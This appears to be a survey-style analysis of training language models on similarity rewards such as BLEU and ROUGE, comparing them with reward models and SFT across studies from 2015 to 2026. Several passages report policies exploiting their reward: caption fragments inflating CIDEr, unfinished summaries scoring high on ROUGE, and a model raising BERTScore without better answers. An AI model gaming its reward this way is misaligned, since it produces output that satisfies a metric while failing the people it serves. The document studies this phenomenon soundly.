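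| Scorer | Agreement | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% | 0.34 |
| Longer answer wins | 65.1% | 0.46 |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% | 0.58 |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% | about 0.64 |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% | 0.69 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% | 0.74 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% | 0.76 |

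The paper gives inconsistent figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in the section reporting the experiment. At the lower figure, the larger model would fall behind the smaller one and lead BLEU by 1.4 points instead of 3.4.

With 889 pairs, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU's 9-point lead over the length rule is secure. The reward models' lead over BLEU is less certain. Even a lead of 3.4 points is under two standard errors of the difference if BLEU and the reward model make independent errors. The sample is too small to show whether the reward models are better than BLEU or only equally good.

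ROUGE-L, BERTScore and the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE all matched human choices about as often as BLEU did, so BLEU's good result did not depend on its particular formula.

#### The choice of reference

When the reference came from the weakest model, BLEU agreed with human choices less often than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Using a strong model's reference instead raised agreement by more than 11 points, with the same answers, votes and formula.

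The mismatch in length between references and answers (correlation −0.78) is part of the explanation. But only nine models wrote references, so a correlation across them would be imprecise.

Using five references raised agreement with human choices by at most about 2 points over a single Claude reference, which gave over 72%. The team added reference models in a fixed order, starting with Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 and adding Claude fourth, so it is hard to separate the effect of more references from the effect of better ones.

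#### Which prompts BLEU handles well

The team repeated the test on 18,219 Arena conversations, using one Claude reference for each, and sorted them by subject. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suggest it did poorly there because equivalent expressions can look different. An answer of "1/2" gets no credit against a reference that has "0.5". The software that splits text into words may also badly handle equations and languages that don't put spaces between words.

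The good result on writing is surprising, because a story or a letter can take many forms. One possible reason is that BLEU detects failures to follow the prompt. In an example from the paper, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The answer with the higher BLEU score shared the reference's language headings and the figure 6.1 (billion). These matches reveal little about style, but they help show whether the answer did what the user asked.

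Li and colleagues, writing a month after *BLEUBERI*, repeat the older view that reference-based metrics match human preferences poorly on long outputs. They cite earlier studies and did not test this themselves. The Arena result doesn't contradict this view for answers over 512 tokens, because Chang and colleagues filtered those out.

#### What leaving out ties does

Removing ties makes sense when measuring agreement, since a tied pair has no right answer. But a policy in training still produces such pairs, and GRPO acts on any difference in their scores. Suppose people see no difference in a quarter of the pairs in a batch. A scorer that agrees with people on 74.2% of the rest would rank 56% of all pairs as people do and reverse 19%. In the remaining 25%, it would reward a difference that people don't see.

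#### Averaging BLEU with a reward model

Chang and colleagues also standardized BLEU and a reward model's score across all examples and averaged the two. With a single Claude reference, the average agreed with people more often than either score alone.

The result shows that BLEU contains some information that the reward model lacks. Under the normal model, averaging a 72% scorer with a 76.7% scorer beats the better one only if the correlation between their scores is below about 0.72. Combining BLEU with the reward model is more promising than combining two scores based on the same reference, because only BLEU depends on the reference, but it still requires a reward model.

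### Why 57% became 74%

The two studies differ greatly when their results are converted to correlations with human choices. In 2020, ROUGE's correlation on the supervised Reddit summaries was 0.22, compared with 0.58 for the reward model. In 2025, BLEU's was 0.69, compared with 0.76 for the larger reward model. The similarity score's correlation thus rose from 37% of the reward model's to 90%. Noisier or more careful human judges can't explain this rise, because human error lowers both correlations in a study by the same factor.

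Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from a single model, while Arena users compared answers from two different models, one of which was often much weaker. The Arena votes also date from 2023, when chatbots more often ignored part of a prompt or got a basic fact wrong, so the 74% may not carry over to answers from current models. Wider gaps in quality raise every scorer's agreement with human choices, but if the scorers' errors stayed the same size, the gaps would have to be about seven times as large to account for the whole change.

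Agreement also depends on the task. The Reddit summaries were at most 48 tokens long and each pair covered the same short post, so two competent ones differed mainly in emphasis and wording. Chatbot answers can run to hundreds of tokens, which gives BLEU more word sequences to count and probably makes a single score less noisy. They can also fail in obvious ways that word overlap detects, such as being in the wrong language or not following a requested format.

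The quality of the references has the most direct evidence, because Chang and colleagues varied the references while holding the answers fixed. The Reddit references were the original posters' own summaries, and labelers preferred those written by the feedback-trained model. Once a policy writes better summaries than the reference, greater similarity to the reference may mean lower quality. The 2025 references came from models much stronger than many of the chatbots being compared.

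GRPO's pairs resemble those in the 2020 study, because one policy writes all the answers to a prompt, but its references can be as good as those in the 2025 study. If the policy is weaker than the model that writes its references, an agreement rate between the two studies' results seems a more reasonable guess than 74%, and the rate should fall as the policy catches up with that model.

### Scores for several qualities at once

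A preference combines several judgments, and a scorer may capture only some of them. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles. The experts gave each summary separate ratings from 1 to 5 for coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the source supports the facts), fluency and relevance.

The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between each scorer and the experts at the system level, using 11 references per article. chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words. Copying density measures the length of the passages that a summary copies from the article, and does not use the references.

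| Scorer | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BLEU | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Copying density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Most scorers did worst on coherence, as expected from their formulas, since matching words or phrases captures little of how one sentence leads to the next. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.07 means ROUGE-L ordered about 54% of system pairs as the experts did. This is the easier kind of test, because the scores are averaged over 100 articles.

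The higher figures for consistency may reflect copying rather than any check on facts. Copying density, which uses no reference, did about as well as BERTScore recall. Summaries that copy long passages are usually faithful to the article, and Fabbri and colleagues suggest this is why scores based on longer word sequences correlate with consistency. That correlation might not hold for a policy that rewords its source more freely.

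With only 16 systems, all these figures are uncertain, and small differences between rows mean little. The 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2 on this dataset runs from −0.09 to 0.84, according to the 2022 paper by Deutsch and colleagues.

One of the 16 models, trained partly with a ROUGE-L reward, scored higher on ROUGE-L than a baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article (0.381 versus 0.361), but experts rated its output as less coherent (2.4 versus 4.2). The model differed from the others in more than its reward, so this example illustrates how a high score can accompany poor writing but doesn't test the effect of ROUGE training.

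Learned reward models also do better on some qualities than others. Gooding and Mansoor trained several on Reddit comparisons and tested them on SummEval. The model that was most accurate on held-out Reddit comparisons scored 0.54 for coherence and 0.74 for relevance, far above ROUGE-1, but only 0.35 for consistency, where ROUGE-1 scored 0.53.

The choice of judges can matter as much as the choice of scorer. Fabbri and colleagues also collected ratings from crowd workers, which had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings. The experts' agreement with one another was only 0.41 at first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see one another's scores and reviewed their largest differences. Arena voters go through no such review, so BLEU's 74% describes how well it matches casual users, and careful readers might choose differently.

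## Early training runs on ROUGE and BLEU, 2015 to 2020

Between 2015 and 2020, researchers trained many translation, summarization and captioning models to raise BLEU, ROUGE or CIDEr. Most reported only the scores, but a few teams also asked people to rate the trained models' outputs. Such ratings are needed to show whether a score still tracks human preference after training.

### Why researchers wanted to train on the score

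Models were usually trained to imitate the references word by word, a method now called SFT. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described two problems with this method.

Training language models to predict the next word had two problems. One was *exposure bias*. In training, the model always continued a correct text, but in use it had to continue its own, so one early mistake could lead to others. The other was that the model learned to predict one word at a time, while researchers judged it by the BLEU or ROUGE score of the whole text.

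An existing remedy for exposure bias fed the model some of its own words during training but kept the reference's next word as the target, which could teach the model errors. For example, if the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the fifth word is still "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" twice.

Training on BLEU itself would address both problems, but ordinary training needs a derivative, which measures how a small change in the network's weights would change the score. BLEU depends on which words the model picks. A slightly larger change in the weights swaps a word and makes BLEU jump, but a tiny change usually swaps none and leaves BLEU the same. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show how to adjust the weights.

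### Policy gradients and baselines

Policy-gradient methods get around this by working with the average score of all the texts the model might write. That average changes smoothly, because the probability $p(y)$ of each text does. If $r(y)$ is the score of text $y$, then

$$\nabla \sum_y p(y)\,r(y)=\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla p(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log p(y)\big].$$

The program samples a text, scores it and raises the text's log-probability in proportion to the score. The score doesn't need to be differentiable, because this update uses only its value.

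BLEU is never negative, so this rule pushes up every sampled text, good or bad, by different amounts. That makes training noisy. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, an estimate of the score to expect, and use $(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log p(y)$ instead. With a baseline of 0.30, a translation that scores 0.20 becomes less likely. The subtraction leaves the average update unchanged as long as $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled text, because

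$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log p(y)\big]=b\,\nabla\sum_y p(y)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The group average in GRPO is a later baseline of the same general kind.

### MIXER

Ranzato and colleagues could not get the policy gradient to work from a random start, because a random model with a vocabulary of thousands of words almost never writes anything that earns a reward. Their algorithm, MIXER, began with ordinary word-by-word training. It then applied the policy gradient to only the last two or three words of each text, then to the last four to six, and so on until it covered the whole text. They estimated the baseline with a linear regression on the network's internal state.

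| Task and score | Word-by-word training | With the model's own words as input | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions, BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, the older remedy for exposure bias achieved four-fifths of MIXER's gain without using BLEU as a reward. The reward mattered more for headlines, but training on ROUGE-2 lowered their BLEU score from 8.16 to 5.80, while training on BLEU raised it to 9.32. The ROUGE-2 reward measured recall, which doesn't penalize extra words. The paper has no human ratings, so we can't tell from it which of the two models wrote better headlines.

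### Self-critical training for image captions

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) used a simpler baseline, the score of the caption the model writes when it picks the most probable word at each step, as it would in normal use. Training makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than this baseline. On the official test server for MSCOCO, a dataset of photos with human captions, the paper's best system scored 114.7 on CIDEr, compared with 104.9 for the previous leader. Self-critical training became a popular way to optimize CIDEr for captions and ROUGE for summaries, according to *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020).

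Rennie and colleagues also trained four models, each on a different score. The table shows how much each score changed from its level after training on word prediction alone.

| Trained on | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
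| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

Each score rose most for the model trained on it. Training on METEOR lowered the other three, so the four scores did not all reward the same things. Training on any other score raised all four, which is more encouraging, although all four depend on the same human captions. This study had no human ratings either.

The team also found that the policy was exploiting the reward. Fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for much of the gain in CIDEr, even though the team used a version with safeguards against gaming. Counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word solved the problem, because an unfinished caption then lost credit for ending in the wrong place.

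### Google's translation system

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) is an early case where people rated a system before and after training on a similarity score. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the team used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU is the lower of the precision and recall of n-grams up to four words long. The baseline was the average score of 15 sampled translations, and the training objective kept a small word-prediction term for stability.

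The team then combined eight English-to-French models and asked people who knew both languages to rate translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6.

| English to French | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reward training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81, but the human rating did not rise. The team suggested that there were too few sentences, that the gain in BLEU was too small for people to notice, or that BLEU did not match quality. The first two reasons are plausible but may not be enough to explain the result. The phrase-based and neural systems differed by 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points, and at that rate a gain of 0.81 BLEU would add about 0.14 points. If the difference between the ratings of a sentence's two translations had a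 standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the mean difference over 500 sentences would be about 0.045, small enough to detect such a gain. The rate is uncertain, though, because phrase-based and neural systems make different kinds of mistakes.

The team got part of the same BLEU gain without reward training by tuning the search for the best translation, adjusting for length and penalizing translations that skipped parts of the source. On the development set, reward training added about 1.7 BLEU with a plain search but only about 0.8 with a tuned one. For English-to-German translation, it slightly lowered the average test score of single models, from 24.67 to 24.60. The team left reward training out of its experiments on Google's production data.

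### News summaries with high ROUGE and low readability

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) applied self-critical training to CNN and Daily Mail news articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. The paper compared three versions of one model. The first was trained only on word prediction, the second continued training on ROUGE-L alone, and the third continued on a mixture of the two objectives. For 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10.

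| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst ratings. Its summaries tended to break into fragments near the end. One about a Formula 1 race included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and trailed off into single words. It still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the word-prediction model's summary scored 41.6. The reference contained the words "Lewis Hamilton has", and ROUGE-1 counts matching words even when the sentence is unfinished.

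The mixture fixed most of this. The word-prediction term penalizes text that would be improbable in a human summary, somewhat like the KL penalty in later methods. The mixed model outscored the word-prediction model on ROUGE and on both ratings, although the rating gains were only about 0.3 points and the paper gives no error bars for them. A readable summary could still be false, as in the Formula 1 example, where the mixed model's summary called the driver Jenson Button "his team mate".

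The team also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

### The same summarizer with two rewards

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) made the most direct comparison of the period by changing the reward while keeping the same summarizer. They began with an existing dataset of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with each summary rated by five crowd workers. The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.29 for ROUGE-1 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L.

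They then trained a small neural network, of the kind later called a preference reward model, to predict which of two summaries of an article had the higher rating. Its input was the article and a summary, without a reference summary, and its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings on held-out summaries.

The summarizer had two parts, one that selected sentences from the article and one that rewrote them. Reinforcement learning trained only the selector. The original reward was mainly ROUGE-L for each sentence, with ROUGE-1 for the finished summary. Böhm and colleagues replaced both ROUGE scores with the learned reward and asked three people to rate the original and modified systems' summaries of 20 articles.

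| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Human rating | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% |

Compared with the ROUGE-trained system, the system trained on the learned reward had lower scores on all three ROUGE measures but a higher average human rating (p = 0.0057). The sample was only 20 articles, but the result doesn't depend on a few extreme ratings. The learned-reward summary was rated higher on 15 articles, lower on 3 and the same on 2, and a sign test on the 18 articles without ties gives p = 0.008. Part of the difference was due to repetition, since six of the ROUGE-trained system's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the learned-reward system's.

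One other difference between the two runs was that Böhm and colleagues made the learned-reward system stop once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference. They chose that limit because the original system's summaries were already about that long, so length probably doesn't explain the result.

In a second test, five people rated summaries of 30 articles by three systems that copied whole sentences. The systems scored 41.5, 40.0 and 39.6 on ROUGE-1, but people ranked them in the opposite order, with ratings of 1.66, 2.27 and 2.52 out of 3, respectively. The system trained on the learned reward had the lowest ROUGE and the highest rating. The systems differed in more than their rewards, and the one with the highest ROUGE wrote summaries about 10% longer than the others, which tends to raise ROUGE at these lengths.

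### Whether the reward caused the gains

A higher BLEU score after training on BLEU doesn't prove that the reward caused the improvement. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Wu, Tian and colleagues described such training as unstable and hard to use with large models, although they got competitive results after studying the settings carefully. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that reinforcement learning rarely improved on newer, stronger systems.

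In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English model on a BLEU reward, which raised its score from 30.31 to 30.73. As a control, they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, and the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward contains no information, and the proof about baselines shows that its average update is zero. But most of the individual updates can still favor the likelier word. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. With a step size of $\alpha$, sampling the likely word widens the gap between the two words' raw scores (the numbers that the network converts to probabilities) by $0.2\alpha$, and sampling the unlikely word narrows it by $1.8\alpha$. The average is $0.9\times0.2\alpha-0.1\times1.8\alpha=0$, but nine updates out of ten favor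 the likely word. Each exact context appears only a few times in a translation model's training, so in most contexts the likely word becomes likelier.

Choshen and colleagues call this the *peakiness effect* and cite earlier evidence that more concentrated probabilities can raise BLEU by themselves. The probabilities in Rennie and colleagues' captioning models also became more concentrated. For one photo, the typical probability per word of the top caption rose from 29% before self-critical training to 82% after.

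Choshen and colleagues also doubted that the reward could correct many errors, because the policy learns only from words it samples and rarely samples words with low probability. In their simulations, the right word became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it started as the second most probable. In the real translation model, when the most probable word was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

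Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the control had tested a model with little room to improve. They used BLEU rewards to train two German-to-English models to translate recorded talks. One had already been trained on the same talks, and no method raised its BLEU by much more than half a point. The other had been trained on different texts and had far more room to improve.

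| Training of the second model | BLEU on talks |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average score as baseline | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 27.08 |
| SFT on the reference translations | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training samples several translations of a sentence (five here) and shifts probability toward the better ones. The constant reward concentrated the second model's probabilities more than any other method, but did not improve its translations. This concentration, called peakiness, therefore cannot explain the other gains. The large benefit from a baseline also shows that pushing the model away from bad outputs helps, as does pushing it toward good ones.

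The two papers are compatible. A BLEU reward adds little when a model already performs about as well as its data allow, and side effects of training can account for the small gain. The content of the reward does matter when the model has much to learn. Telling these cases apart requires a control with an uninformative reward, an idea researchers returned to in 2025 with random rewards.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results give less support to BLEU as a practical reward. SFT on the same references beat every reward method, and anyone who can compute BLEU already has those references. This doesn't undermine their argument, because they used BLEU to simulate human feedback in situations without references. But they collected no human ratings, so their gains show only that training on BLEU can raise BLEU.

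### The move to human comparisons

Böhm and colleagues showed that a reward learned from a few thousand ratings could beat ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues built on that work in 2020 with much larger models and many more human judgments. They measured how often labelers preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the reference summary.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, won 61% of these comparisons, while a model ten times larger, trained only with supervised fine-tuning, won 43%. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explains some of their advantage. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates by about 5 points, but the feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65%.

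These figures compare human feedback with SFT, not with a ROUGE reward. A ROUGE reward would not encourage a model to surpass the references, though, because an exact copy of one already earns the highest score. Direct evidence against ROUGE came from Böhm and colleagues' experiment, from ROUGE's low agreement with labelers, and from a test in which selecting summaries by ROUGE soon stopped improving them. The learned reward also detected differences in meaning that word overlap misses. When Stiennon and colleagues reversed the participants' roles in reference summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the originals 97% of the time. However, it was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved summaries by shortening them, it preferred the new versions only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

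## Training instruction-following models on these scores since 2025

Before 2020, most models trained on BLEU or ROUGE did one job, such as translating or summarizing. Since 2025, three studies have used similarity rewards to train models that answer many kinds of requests, and their results seem to conflict. In one, BLEU worked nearly as well as a preference reward model. In another, training with ROUGE-L and BERTScore lowered the scores an LLM judge gave. In the third, training with BLEU greatly improved two models, but supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts improved them more.

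### The BLEUBERI runs

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang and colleagues trained three *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training as assistants. Two were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The third, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, followed prompts too poorly for GRPO, so the team first gave it one pass of SFT on 50,000 examples.

Those examples came from Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts with reference answers, and most asked for some kind of writing. People wrote 45% of the references, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The team had the base model answer the prompts, scored the answers with BLEU and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. They then trained with GRPO for one pass over these prompts, generating eight answers of up to 512 tokens for each.

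The team tested the trained models on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
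| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The random reward scored each answer between 0 and 1 regardless of its content. Chang and colleagues included this control because another team had found that random rewards improved some Qwen models at math. Here the random reward raised the 7B model's average by 1 point and lowered the 3B model's by more than 4. The 7B model's 10-point gain from BLEU therefore came from what BLEU measures, not from side effects of GRPO.

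The reward model's 1.3-point lead on the 7B model is too small to mean much. It comes entirely from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. The model trained on the reward model scored 76.8 there, and the one trained on BLEU scored 70.8. On the other three benchmarks they differed by at most 0.6 points. With only 1,000 training prompts, BLEU came out ahead, 45.3 to 44.1. The reward model's advantage is clearer on the 3B model, where it led on all four benchmarks.

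BLEU compares less well with SFT. One pass of SFT over the 5,000 references takes about 156 updates, while GRPO made 1,250. When Chang and colleagues also gave SFT 1,250 updates, it beat the BLEU reward by 1.2 points on the 7B model and 3.9 on the 3B model, and tied with it on Llama. They say that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, because the methods work so differently. But SFT uses the same references and doesn't have to generate answers during training, so these scores give little practical reason to choose BLEU over SFT.

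### Which prompts and references worked

The 7B model's score depended heavily on which prompts it trained on. In runs with 1,000 prompts each, the score rose from 34.3 to 45.3 with the prompts that had the lowest initial BLEU, to 40.7 with random prompts and to 38.8 with prompts of medium difficulty. With the prompts that had the highest initial BLEU, it fell slightly, to 33.4.

An example from the paper suggests why hard prompts help. A user asked for four headlines about a discovery in renewable energy, and the base model wrote about counting fruit in two baskets, with Python code and some Korean. The model trained on BLEU wrote four headlines. A crude overlap score can easily distinguish these two answers, and the base model probably fails this badly on many of the prompts where its initial BLEU is low.

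The team also varied the references. With 1,000 prompts, the original Tulu 3 references gave the best result.

| Source of the references | Average after BLEU training |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (people and language models) | 45.3 |
| Five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Training with Gemini's references produced almost no improvement, although BLEU had agreed with human choices nearly as often using them as using Claude's. Across the five language models that wrote references, the correlation between BLEU's agreement rate and the trained model's score was 0.34. Five models are too few to measure a correlation well, but the Gemini result shows that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that training will improve the model much.

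Length may be the reason, though nobody has tested this. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, while the training runs cut answers off at 512. If the policy could rarely match a reference's length, BLEU would mostly have measured length.

Changing the scorer made less difference than changing the references. With five references per prompt, training with BERTScore or BLEU gave an average of 44.2, and training with the harmonic mean of BLEU and ROUGE-L gave 41.6. The sum of BLEU and the reward model's score had agreed with human choices more often than either did alone, but training with it gave 43.9, slightly below both BLEU (45.3) and the reward model (44.1). Asking the model to write out its reasoning before each answer lowered the BLEU run's average from 45.3 to 38.6.

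### Factual accuracy

Chang and colleagues also tested whether BLEU training made the 7B model more accurate, using an automatic method called VeriScore. One language model splits an answer into separate claims, and another compares each claim with web search results. If an answer has $S$ supported claims among $C$ claims in total, its score is

$$F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad P=\frac{S}{C},\qquad R=\min\!\Big(\frac{S}{K},\,1\Big),$$

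where $K$ is the typical number of claims for that set of questions. With $K=4$, an answer with two claims, both supported, scores 0.67. An answer with eight claims, four of them supported, also scores 0.67, so the formula gives a short accurate answer no advantage over a long one that is half wrong.

| Questions | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (recent facts) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
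| LongFact (long factual answers) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (history) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The precision figures are stronger evidence for BLEU, because adding claims doesn't automatically raise them. On FreshQA, web searches supported 64% of the BLEU-trained model's claims, compared with 57% for the SFT model and 56% for the model trained with a reward model. The BLEU-trained model also had the highest precision on the other two sets, by 1 to 4 points. Rewarding overlap with a mostly accurate reference may well favor answers that repeat its names and figures.

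VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer gets the main point right. When asked the age of the oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022. They gave three different birth dates, none of which passed the check. The BLEU-trained model's answer also included filler about the wars Tanaka had lived through, and several of these claims passed. VeriScore also accepted the claim that Tanaka was the oldest living person, but rejected the claim that she was still alive in October 2023.

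### The human comparison

Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models trained on BLEU and on the reward model, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, but neither had helped set up the task. The team first removed stock openings, because they would have identified the models. The BLEU-trained model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the other model began 35% with "Sure!".

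One annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that people found the two models equally good. But "at least as good" counts every tie in favor of BLEU. If a share $t$ of the pairs are ties and the two models win equally often, the rate for either model is

$$t+\frac{1-t}{2}=\frac{1+t}{2}.$$

If 30% of comparisons are ties, two equally good models would each be rated "at least as good" 65% of the time. A model can therefore have a rate just above 50% while losing far more comparisons than it wins.

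The published figures show that BLEU lost more judgments than it won. The two rates correspond to 81 and 63 pairs, so 144 of the 240 judgments were wins or ties for BLEU and 96 were losses. Both annotators expressed a clear preference on only 63 of the 120 pairs, so at least one called a tie on each of the other 57. At least 57 of the 144 judgments were therefore ties, which leaves BLEU with at most 87 wins.

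Chance could explain a split of 87 to 96, but if both annotators called ties on some of the same pairs, BLEU had fewer wins than that. The comparison is consistent with both equal quality and a moderate preference for the reward model. The annotators' agreement was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Similarity rewards on already tuned models

A month after *BLEUBERI*, Li and colleagues published runs that used ROUGE-L and BERTScore as baselines for PrefBERT, their own trained scorer. Chang also co-authored this paper. The policies were the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct models, which Alibaba had already tuned as assistants.

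The 29,536 training prompts came from three sources: the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with users' answers as references; Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers by an early OpenAI model; and a set of web documents paired with instructions that a language model wrote to fit them. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers to new prompts from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated a smaller sample from the 3B models.

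| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 |

GPT-4 gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 39% of the smaller model's answers before training, but only 9% after the ROUGE-L run and 7% after the BERTScore run.

For the 3B model, human raters gave slightly higher scores after training, while GPT-4 gave lower ones. The human gains are probably not real. The team sampled 50 prompts from each of three sources, and weighting the sources equally gives average human ratings of 3.27 for the starting model, 3.20 for ROUGE-L and 3.18 for BERTScore. The paper's overall averages must weight the sources differently. Under either weighting, the differences are about what chance would produce with 150 prompts, so the human ratings show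 no clear change.

Li and colleagues describe both models' answers as generic. When asked to categorize machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, both models defined each term without sorting the terms into categories. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a much larger Qwen model, which the raters liked best, also replied with three definitions.

The evidence that ROUGE-L training increases repetition is firmer. The share of repeated word pairs rose from 4.7% to 8.6% after this training, about the same as after SFT, whereas it was 4.6% after BERTScore training. In an answer about the Tesla Model 3, the ROUGE-L model mentioned the same safety features twice.

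Li and colleagues suspect that the training signal was too weak, because the average reward rose by only 0.05 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BERTScore during training. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a small rise is poor evidence of a weak signal. A rise of 0.25 is also large for BERTScore, which suggests that the 3B policy learned to raise its score without improving its answers.

### BLEU as another team's baseline

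Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, used BLEU as a baseline for RLVRR, a reward based on keywords and stylistic features of the reference answer. They randomly sampled 10,000 prompts from a larger set, used GPT-4o-mini's answers as references, and averaged three runs of each method. The table shows the average over five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-3B base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
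|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.6 | 9.6 | 40.9 |
| Random reward | 12.6 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| BLEU reward | 31.6 | 23.8 | 39.4 |
| SFT, three passes | 36.3 | 26.7 | 43.1 |
| Reward model | 37.3 | 28.8 | 44.3 |

Training with BLEU as the reward nearly tripled the 7B model's average score, while the random reward again barely improved the base models. But SFT on the same number of examples and training with the reward model both did better than BLEU on all three models.

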